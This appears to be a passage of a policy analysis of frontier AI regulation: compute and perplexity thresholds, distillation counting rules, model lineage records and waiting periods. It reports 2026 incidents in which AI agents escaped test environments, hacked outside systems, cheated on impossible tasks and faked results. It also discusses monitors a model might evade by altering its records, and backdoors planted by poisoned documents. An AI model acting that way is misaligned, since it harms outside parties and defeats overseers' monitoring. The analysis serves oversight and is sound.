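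The right policy depends on which reading is closer to the truth. If better isolation is enough, a regulator could set standards for test environments, require prompt reports of incidents and otherwise leave development alone. Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that some interference with outsiders would be acceptable if OpenAI could easily pay for any damage and did so. If the damage could be catastrophic, compensation afterwards would not be enough, and the developer would need to show that it could contain a model before training it further.

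### Evidence that would decide between them

If poor security is the main cause, incidents should become rare once companies repair their networks and extend their monitoring, and should stay rare as models improve over the next few generations. If capability is the main cause, these repairs should work for a while and then fail when a stronger model arrives.

The first results after the repairs are mixed. Both companies paused some training in August, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks. In September OpenAI's monitoring caught a breach in minutes, whereas an alert in July had taken more than a week. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours. These are large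 improvements in detection, but a model still found a gap in a network that OpenAI had just spent weeks strengthening. OpenAI also says that the reward signal in that run already penalised the behaviour correctly, so a badly designed grader does not explain it.

A controlled experiment would be more informative than waiting for accidents. Researchers could test several generations of models in the same environment, with the same flaw and a connection to a simulated internet. They could then count how often each model looks for a way out, how often it succeeds and how often it stops by itself. Repeating the experiment with stronger isolation would show how much protection each improvement adds, and whether that protection holds against the next model.

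Companies would also need to publish how many runs they had checked, along with the incidents they found. Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 runs are a rate of about one in 23,500. At that rate, and if runs were independent, Anthropic would need about 70,000 runs before the chance of seeing no break-ins fell to 5 per cent. The real number would be higher, because four of the six break-ins came from the same test scenario. A few months without a break-in would therefore be weak evidence that the rate had fallen, unless the company ran a great many tests.

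OpenAI's claim about its current monitoring also needs an independent check. OpenAI tuned its monitors in hindsight during the investigation, so their success on the July records is weak evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar kind of attack. A fairer test would use attacks the monitoring team had never seen, including some in which a model alters its own records.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the training data and permission to run the models. The researchers could then repeat an incident while changing one thing at a time, such as the network, the instructions or the reward. If a model stopped attacking outside systems once its task was solvable,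 making test tasks solvable would be a simple remedy, but better test design would not be enough if the model kept trying to escape whatever the researchers changed.

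## Whether training compute still picks out the models that need scrutiny

To prevent incidents like those of 2026, a regulator first needs to know which models could cause them. Most frontier AI laws identify these models by a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or developer. The threshold is useful only if it covers most of the models that need scrutiny without covering too many that don't.

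### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate fairly accurately how much compute a training run will take before the run starts, when nobody can yet test the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares two estimates for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation.

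Compute has also tracked capability. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting text. Total compute also helps to forecast a model's average score across many tasks, but it poorly predicts whether the model can do a specific task, such as writing a working exploit.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 for using compute as a first filter to pick out a small group of models for closer examination. The results would determine what the developer had to do next. Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds the same year. According to Erben and colleagues' summary, she argued that smaller models often outperform larger ones, that nobody has given a clear scientific reason for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and that policies don't specify how to count newer training techniques.

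Some of these errors are acceptable if regulators have another way to catch the models a filter misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold. Erben and colleagues rely on this power in their reply to Hooker. But in February 2026 the Commission gave low priority to further rules on the criteria for designation, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Developers of smaller models have little idea when the Commission would use the power.

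### What the rules count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies two training-compute thresholds, the lower of which is 10²³ FLOP. A model above this threshold normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP because training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about that much compute. It allows exceptions both above and below the threshold. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is outside the rules even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP.

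Above the higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and imposes extra duties on its developer. The developer can contest the presumption with benchmark results or other evidence that the model is well behind the most advanced ones, but can't avoid the duties by arguing that its safeguards have made a powerful model safe.

For the higher threshold, developers should generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is public. Under the annex to the guidelines, this includes the "forward passes used to generate the data, including discarded data". A forward pass is one run of an input through a model. If a model writes 100 solutions and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers can leave out safety tests, failed experiments,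 and the training of distillation teachers and models that score answers.

The guidelines let developers estimate compute from the model's design or from the chips they used. The chip method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieve. For Heron:

20,000 × (3 × 10⁶ seconds) × (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) × 0.4 = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An estimate only has to be accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be on either side of the higher threshold. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models, and the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Under the Commission's approach, a developer close to the threshold could choose whichever method gives the lower estimate. Erben and colleagues would instead require both estimates and take their geometric mean (the square root of their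 product). If one method gives 8 × 10²⁴ and the other 1.12 × 10²⁵, the result is about 9.5 × 10²⁴.

California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and requires developers to count the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. The state amended the act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, so later training probably counts there too. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, so a developer could reasonably leave out the compute used to generate it.

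Erben and colleagues would count compute that directly changes a model's parameters, plus any compute that generates training material specific to that model in its current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on the move took about 10¹¹. Counting only the training would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. Reinforcement learning for language models also uses compute to generate training material, because the model must attempt a task before it can learn from the attempt.

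They would leave out synthetic text that other developers could reuse, treating it much like text written by people. They acknowledge that this conflicts with a recital of the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. But they point out that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. A developer that buys training data may not know how large the supplier's model was or how many drafts the supplier threw away. This is a serious practical objection to the Commission's rule, and the Commission accepts part of it by exempting public synthetic data, which developers may be unable to tell apart from other public text.

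### A teacher and a student

An invented example shows how much the choice of counting rule matters. A company trains a teacher model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and never releases it. The teacher has 200 billion active parameters and writes two trillion tokens of private training data. Writing takes only the 2 FLOP per parameter per token needed for prediction:

2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8 × 10²³ FLOP

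The company then trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including the teacher's text:

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| What the student's count includes | Total FLOP | Where this count applies |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | California, on a plain reading; the EU if the teacher's text is public |
| Its own training and the teacher's writing | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | The EU if the text is private |
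| Its own training, the teacher's writing and the teacher's training | About 3.04 × 10²⁶ | The EU only if the student also reuses the teacher's weights |

The student is a general-purpose model under EU rules by any of these counts, but only the last puts it above 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission adds the teacher's training compute to the student's when a developer builds the student from the teacher's weights, for example by removing some of the parameters and training the rest further. It leaves the teacher's compute out if the student learns only from the teacher's text.

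Counting discarded drafts can also change the result. If the company keeps only one draft in ten, the teacher has to generate 20 trillion tokens to supply two trillion. That takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the student's total to 1.07 × 10²⁵, just above the EU threshold. Counting these drafts makes some sense, since selection probably improves the student. But the company could lower the total to 2.7 × 10²⁴, without changing the student, by publishing the selected text.

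Erben and colleagues would normally count 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this student. However, they also count the teacher's forward passes when distillation uses soft labels, which are the probabilities the teacher gives to possible next tokens. Soft labels for all 15 trillion tokens would add 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing the total to 8.7 × 10²⁴. Two students of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, can therefore have very different counts.

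The smaller totals leave out most of the computation behind the student's training data. But adding the teacher's whole training run would overstate the student's compute. If the company trained 50 students, each would be assigned the full 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, including a tiny one with very limited abilities. Erben and colleagues say it is exceptionally difficult to work out how much of an auxiliary model's training compute ends up as better data for the main model. A single number isn't enough to decide whether the student needs scrutiny, because that depends on what it learned from the teacher.

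SB 53 would still impose some duties on the company, because training the teacher makes it a frontier developer. If its revenue is high enough, it must publish a safety framework and assess the risks of using the teacher internally. But it would not have to publish a report on the student as a new frontier model. Another company that obtained the teacher's text and trained an identical student might have no duties under SB 53.

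The EU's rules might apply to the teacher model directly. The European Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. Generating the training data for a commercial student model could qualify, though the Commission's guidelines do not discuss this case.

### Modifying somebody else's model

A company might take another developer's model and train it further instead of training a student. The European Commission generally treats the company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Heron, that threshold is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

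Original developers do not always disclose their training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the figure, it instead uses a third of the relevant EU threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that spent 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on modifying Heron would become a provider if it could not estimate Heron's training compute, but not if it knew the true figure.

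The Commission made the test relative because a larger model takes more compute to train on the same amount of data. If the teacher model's owner shared the model's weights and disclosed its training compute, another company could use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the model without becoming a provider, even though that is nine times the EU threshold for systemic risk.

Most modifications use far less than a third of the original model's training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of training on human-style preferences for Tülu 405B, a modified version of Llama, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training the original model took about 80,000 times as much. The extra round raised Tülu's average test score only from 58.2 to 61.2, but Erben and colleagues warn that methods using so little compute can greatly improve particular abilities. Attackers can also strip an open-weight model's safeguards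 with very little fine-tuning, as O'Brien and colleagues noted. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the one-third test and calls the test mainly forward-looking. The rule will cover a company that almost retrains a model, but it is badly suited to finding someone who makes a model more dangerous with a small change.

### Reasoning at the time of use

Reasoning models often do better when they write a longer chain of thought before they answer. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a 500-token answer from Heron takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If Heron first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the compute used rises about a hundredfold, to 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Its training compute is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in both cases. A training compute threshold therefore doesn't distinguish between the two uses, even if Heron can solve a problem only when it reasons first.

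A model below the threshold can also make up some of the difference after training through repeated attempts, at least on tasks where it has some chance of success and can recognise a right answer. Suppose the student in the earlier example has a 1 in 50 chance of writing a working exploit on each attempt and can check each one by running it. If the attempts are independent, it has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. The student can also write nearly seven times as many tokens as its teacher for the same amount of compute.

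Post-training has further weakened the link between training compute and capability. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B took about 1 per cent as much compute as its pre-training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20 per cent of its compute for the reasoning model R1 on post-training, which improved the model's reasoning much more than one would expect from that share. Erben and colleagues caution that R1 is a single case.

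They also warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept the same base models and improved them with post-training that used little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of this. OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict text, published in November 2026, makes this less clear. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although almost three years separate them. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5.

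This is good evidence against a threshold that counts only pre-training. It is weaker evidence against the EU and California thresholds, which include reinforcement learning, because the record does not show how much compute OpenAI used for post-training. If that amount was very large, a cumulative count would have registered the change. Neither law counts the compute a model uses to reason for customers after release. Including it would be awkward because a developer can't know before training how long users will let the model think.

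### A threshold with two purposes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on synthetic data, using about 2 per cent of its original training compute. Its score on a school maths test rose from 45 to 68 per cent. Earlier models had needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80 per cent. The gain is easy to overstate, because small models that do well on one test may still lack the broader reasoning of large ones.

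Meanwhile, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. The two trends would require moving a threshold in opposite directions. Suppose legislators chose 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, and each year the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds while the largest training runs grew 4.5-fold. To keep covering models with the same abilities, the threshold would have had to fall to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by 2026. But to keep its place relative to the largest training runs, it would have had to rise to about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 2,500 times as high.

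A regulator therefore has to decide what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues think it should identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that officials learn about new abilities early. They recommend reviewing the EU threshold twice a year and raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would no longer cover Heron. Their projections of how many models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000, so the Commission could not have relied on them to plan its staffing.

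They also consider a threshold that moves automatically, for example to a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 3 × 10²⁵ and Heron would again fall below it. This works only if somebody knows about the largest run. A company that never released its teacher might not disclose the compute, or might time the disclosure to influence which rivals the rule covered.

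The Commission has been slow to decide whether to update the compute threshold. A review was among its priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and EU governments. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

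Raising the training compute threshold would let officials concentrate on the newest models. It would not address dangerous abilities that first appear in a frontier model and later become available in models trained with much less compute. Officials would need to designate those models individually or use a different trigger.

### Capability tests and company size

Testing what a model can do is the most direct alternative to measuring training compute. The scrutiny a distilled model faced would then depend on its own abilities, however much compute its teacher had used. Capability tests can also detect a dangerous skill that a developer added with little compute in post-training.

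But a model has to exist before it can be tested, so testing can't identify in advance which training runs need review. The result also depends on the test conditions. A tester who gave the student one attempt at writing an exploit would report a 2 per cent success rate, while one who allowed 200 attempts would report 98 per cent. A law based on capability would have to specify the number of attempts, the time for reasoning and the available tools, then update them as ordinary use changed. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection also applies, because a developer has less reason to look hard for an ability if finding it brings new duties.

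The EU's legal test for systemic risk is already based on capability, and high training compute creates a presumption that a model meets it. The test compares a model with the most advanced models of the time, so the standard rises as the frontier advances. This suits a regulator watching for new dangers, but it is less suited to hazards that don't depend on how a model compares with others, because a model that can help someone culture a virus is no safer after a better one appears.

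A trigger based on company size would cover both the teacher and student models if one large company made them, but it could miss a similar student that a small firm trained on someone else's data.

### Limits based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring how well a model has learned to predict text instead of how much compute its training used. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he calls for common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, with each limit tied to a milestone in understanding and monitoring models.

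To calculate perplexity, a developer runs the model on text that was not in its training data. At each step it records the probability, p, that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all tokens

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, its log-perplexity is about 0.92 and its perplexity about 2.5. This means its predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among two and a half equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean better predictions.

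Pachocki's figures are log-perplexities on OpenAI's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the company's newest models score below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37 per cent to 40 and then to more than 45. Pachocki associates these small steps with large changes in ability. He says OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 (a typical probability of about 50 per cent), but admits that he does not know what they will be.

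PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he did not propose a first limit or a date. One milestone he suggests is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. On 30 November, OpenAI described perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds, and monitoring as the main test for passing the first threshold.

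Basing limits on perplexity would solve some of the problems with counting compute. A more efficient training method lowers a model's perplexity even if the compute stays the same. A student model's perplexity would reflect what it had learned about predicting text, with no need to trace the teacher's discarded drafts. Developers also measure prediction errors throughout pre-training, so they could stop a run when it approached a limit. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute alone because efficiency gains seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

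Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses. One is that scores from different companies are hard to compare, because the companies use different test data and training data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln p is 1,000 for each. If the first divides the passage into 1,100 tokens and the second into 1,250, their log-perplexities are 0.91 and 0.80. The second model appears to be well ahead, by about as much as OpenAI's recent models are ahead of GPT-4, but the whole difference comes from how the two models divide the passage.

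Microsoft avoided this problem when it reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, because it used the same tokenizer as OpenAI and OpenAI gave it access to the test data. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring bits per byte in future. This measure divides the total prediction error by the size of the text instead of the number of tokens, so both models in the example would get the same score. Developers would still need to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data.

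Perplexity also does not correspond to any task that people care about. Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS. Mowshowitz questions how much the fall in perplexity explains the leap in mathematics, because the models were improving in many other ways at the same time. A limit at 0.70 would rest on an extrapolation from a few models at one company, and that company could not predict which abilities would appear at earlier scores.

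The biggest problem for safety is that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from reasoning. Pachocki says that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. If developers had agreed on a limit of 0.85 in 2023, GPT-5.2 would apparently have been permitted along with GPT-4, despite its far greater abilities. Cumulative training compute is a better measure in this respect because it includes the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason.

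Finally, some text is impossible to predict, so there is a floor below which a model's score can't fall, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, moving from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and moving from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what remained. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger gains in intelligence, so later limits would have to be closer together and the measurements more precise. That may be difficult with the present data. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's test set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of its curve may be a measurement artefact.

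## Whether making a model can be separated from making its inputs

A rule based on compute, capability or perplexity applies to one model at a time, so a regulator has to know where one model's development ends and the next one's begins. This is easy if the inputs are passive. Chips, software packages and human-written text do nothing by themselves. People decide how to combine them, and only the final training run produces something that can act. A regulator could then examine just that run and the resulting model, without scrutinizing the makers of the inputs.

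*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, describes AI development as many bounded tasks that different AI systems can automate. Each system has limited time and resources and a defined product to deliver, so AI can speed up AI research without any single system having the goal of improving itself.

Drexler's account allows for AI doing much of the development work. It is harder to apply when one general-purpose model does many of the tasks at once, and when that model produces the data and scores used to train its successor.

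### What one model can pass to the next

Heron's predecessor, Egret, generated the ten million worked maths solutions in Heron's dataset, so they carry its knowledge, its way of explaining things and its mistakes. If 1 per cent contain a false step and an automatic checker catches 95 per cent of those, 5,000 flawed solutions remain. Scattered errors would matter little, but if Egret makes the same mistake every time, Heron trains on 5,000 examples of it. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor, but they designed those documents for the purpose, and an accidental error would probably have a weaker effect.

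Distillation with soft labels can pass on more than the text contains, because the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher gave to tokens it didn't output. Suppose Egret gives slightly too high a probability to agreeing with the user. Heron can learn that tendency from the probabilities even if a filter has removed every flattering sentence from the text, so a reviewer who read only the text would miss it.

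When one model scores another's attempts, it passes on its preferences through the answers it selects for training. Suppose a tenth of a model's answers flatter the user, and the grader is twice as likely to keep a flattering answer as a plain one. About 18 per cent of the answers kept for training will then be flattering. If the next model copies that share and the same grader selects from its answers, the figure rises to 31 per cent, and one generation later to 47 per cent. Each answer might look acceptable by itself, so a reviewer would have to compare the kept answers with the discarded ones to find the bias, and the developer would need to save both.

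Models can also write RL environments, including the graders. If Egret gets a tax rule wrong, it may write a task and a grader that repeat the error, and the grader will penalize Heron for the right answer. Egret might also write very few tasks in which the right response is to report that the task is impossible. Heron would then get little practice at giving up, which matters because impossible tasks were much of the reason the agents that attacked Hugging Face cheated.

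As a data filter, Egret would select which documents Heron is trained on without adding any of its own. Its errors would leave gaps in Heron's knowledge or let in hazardous knowledge. Filtering is one of the easier contributions to audit, because people can read both the kept and the removed documents. Developers already use training inputs to correct a model's behaviour. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is reviewing its RL environments and pre-training data to improve alignment.

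If Egret writes training code, a mistake can affect every later model trained with it. One wrong line might switch off the penalty for acting outside a task, and Heron would learn worse behavior even though its dataset contained none of Egret's text. Engineers can at least read the code, test it and look up who approved each change.

A model that proposes experiments influences which methods the developer tries. Egret might suggest 50 ways to improve Heron's reasoning and leave out the one that would have kept the reasoning easy to monitor. Heron's data and code would not show the omission. A reviewer could notice it only if they knew the field well enough to ask why nobody had tried the missing method.

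### The reported use of Claude 3.5 Opus

Claude 3.5 Opus is an early reported example of one model supplying several inputs to another. Anthropic had said it would release this large model in 2024 but did not. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished training it and used it to improve a smaller model that it did sell, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus was reportedly used to generate synthetic data and for reward modelling, which means scoring another model's outputs. SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was using an unreleased model called Orion in a similar way.

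Larger models cost more to run, which is why Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the earlier Claude 3.0 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a company can move most of a large model's ability into a smaller one, it has a good commercial reason to do so and little reason to sell the large one.

Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* accepts that Anthropic trained Opus and held it back, but doubts that its value for training other models was the whole explanation. Some customers will pay a lot for a much better model, so Anthropic would probably have released Opus if its performance had been outstanding. Bloomberg had also reported that Opus was behind schedule. Both explanations could be true, since a model that disappoints as a product can still be useful for training others.

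If the report is right, a larger model that never faced a release gate helped shape a smaller one that many people used. A count of the smaller model's training compute could also have left out most of the compute used to train the larger one, as in the earlier teacher-student example.

### How much of the work models do

Anthropic has published the most about AI's part in its own research. Its *When AI builds itself* describes how the work changed. Until 2023, people wrote the code and documents themselves. They then began using chatbots for short pieces of code, which they copied into their editors. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited whole files.

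In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, and AI models wrote 80 per cent of the company's code, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Both figures come from Anthropic, and they may measure different things. If engineers wrote nearly all their own code in 2024, a fifth of eight times as much means that they now write 1.6 times as much by hand as they did then, which seems unlikely. The amount of code is also a poor measure of progress, because an agent can write 500 lines where 50 would do.

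A second measure is meant to show how much responsibility Claude has for the work. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's index shows Claude "leading" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure would be too high if those models overrate the contributions of models like themselves. Earlier in the year, Scientific American asked Anthropic about criticism that it had overstated what its systems can do, and got no reply.

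METR's November assessment is better evidence because it measures results and comes from outside the company. METR estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express reports that the pace had risen 1.9-fold on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

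METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If that share applies to the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The benchmarks mostly have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Even the people who saw the evidence Anthropic redacted found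 more than one plausible interpretation for much of it.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, estimating in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's speed can differ from the company's. The two figures conflict less than they seem to. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast, since the unchanged part would take up most of the time.

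The result still surprised some informed observers. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

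None of this is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement and each round speeds up the next. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei distinguishes this from using AI as an aid and says models cannot yet improve themselves this way. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use models mainly as assistants. In a statement in ETV Bharat, McCandlish says METR thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

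Whether a person or an agent starts a training run affects the speed of development more than what the next model inherits. A flawed grader can pass its preferences to that model in either case. The inputs can therefore become hard to separate from the models that made them well before anyone builds a system that improves itself without human help.

### Keeping a record of model lineage

One response is to require a record of model lineage, which lists the earlier models that supplied data, scores, code or weights to a given model. Part of Heron's record might look like this:

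| Contributor | What it supplied | What the developer should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Egret, version 14 | Ten million maths solutions | The solutions, the discarded drafts and the checker's results |
| Egret, version 17 | Scores for 30 per cent of RL attempts | The grading instructions, the attempts and the scores |
| A small classifier | Decisions on which biology papers to remove | Samples of the kept and removed papers |
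| A supplier's model | Tasks and graders for 5,000 coding environments | The model's name and version, and the grading code |
| A coding agent built on Egret | Changes to the training code | Each change, its tests and the person who approved it |

The record is most useful after something goes wrong. If engineers discover that version 17 of Egret gave high scores to false claims of success, they can find every model it graded and test those models for the same fault. Without the record, they would have to test every model or guess which ones were affected. OpenAI needed this kind of information after the July attack, when it stopped training and running models derived from the one responsible.

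Software can record a contribution with little effort when it is made, but recording it later may be impossible. Saving every discarded draft would take more storage, so a developer might keep a random sample. A sample is enough to detect a grader that favours flattering answers, though it could miss a preference that rarely appears.

A lineage record cannot establish what passed from one model to another. The experiments with poisoned documents showed that the size of a contribution is a poor guide to its effect. Training on a few thousand of version 14's solutions might have introduced an undesirable behavior into Heron, even if version 17 graded a million attempts without doing any harm.

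The record also gets less reliable further back. If five models contributed to Heron, and five to each model before it, the third generation back could contain up to 125 contributors, though many would be the same models. Some would belong to suppliers who kept no records, and public web pages also contain text from unknown models. A complete record is therefore unrealistic, but a developer could reasonably be expected to know which models it deliberately used and what each did.

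### Reviewing a model before it contributes

A regulator could also require a review before a model supplies anything to its successor. Amodei has proposed something close to this, an assessment before a model is used internally. It would cover alignment, monitoring and security, and the authorities could stop the use if the risk to society was unacceptable. Generating training data is a form of internal use, so the assessment should apply to it, provided the law makes that clear.

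Reviewing Egret before it writes the maths solutions is attractive because the developer can still fix any fault the reviewer finds, or use another model. If the fault is found after Heron's pre-training, the developer might have to repeat the run to be confident of removing the fault's effects. A five-week run on 20,000 chips would cost about $34 million at $2 per chip-hour, on top of the lost time.

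But a review of new frontier models would miss some of the models used to build them. The small classifier that filters biology papers would never count as a frontier model, yet its mistakes affect the data Heron is trained on. A developer might also start using an old model for a new purpose, such as grading, years after that model was assessed. Or it may write tasks with another company's open-weight model, which nobody has assessed for that purpose.

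The reviewers may depend on models too. Heron's developer might use Egret to read millions of Heron's transcripts and flag bad behaviour, but Egret could miss the faults it passed on to Heron. A model from another company would be a better check, although two models trained on much of the same web text may miss some of the same faults. People would still have to read a sample of the transcripts that neither model flagged.

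### Waiting before a model helps to build its successor

Amodei also proposes limiting the speed of the loop. A company that had trained a much more capable model could not use it to advance later frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the period. Safety work would be exempt.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier", according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The wait begins when training ends. During it, Anthropic may use the model for security and safety research once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. The purpose is to give human researchers time to study the new model, according to Mynavi News. Global News reports that Anthropic presents the wait as an experiment and that Amodei said it might get longer.

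A simple calculation shows the largest effect a wait could have. Suppose the work from one trained model to the next takes 60 days, and only the newest model speeds that work, so that nothing useful happens while it is off limits:

| Wait after training | Days per generation | Generations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 6.1 |
| 14 days | 74 | 4.9 |
| 60 days | 120 | 3.0 |
| 90 days | 150 | 2.4 |

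Sixty days is a plausible length for a generation. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. It is not clear, however, that each model helped to build the next.

Engineers can keep working with the previous model during the wait, so it is unrealistic to assume that only the newest model speeds the work. If they work at 80 per cent of full speed with the previous model, they finish 48 days' worth of work during a 60-day wait and need only another 12 days once the new model is available. A generation then takes 72 days, so 5.1 generations fit in a year instead of 3.0. With a 14-day wait, 5.8 would fit, almost as many as with no wait.

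Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach a similar conclusion using the AI Futures Project's more detailed model of how AI might speed up AI research. They find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days in total and a 14-day wait by 37, which is only two to three times the length of a single wait. They explain that the delay is this short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back.

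Amodei argued in September that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it gained an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would gain less time than that. Their exact figures depend on an uncertain forecast of how research would accelerate, but they are right that a wait slows the work less when the previous model is closer to the new one.

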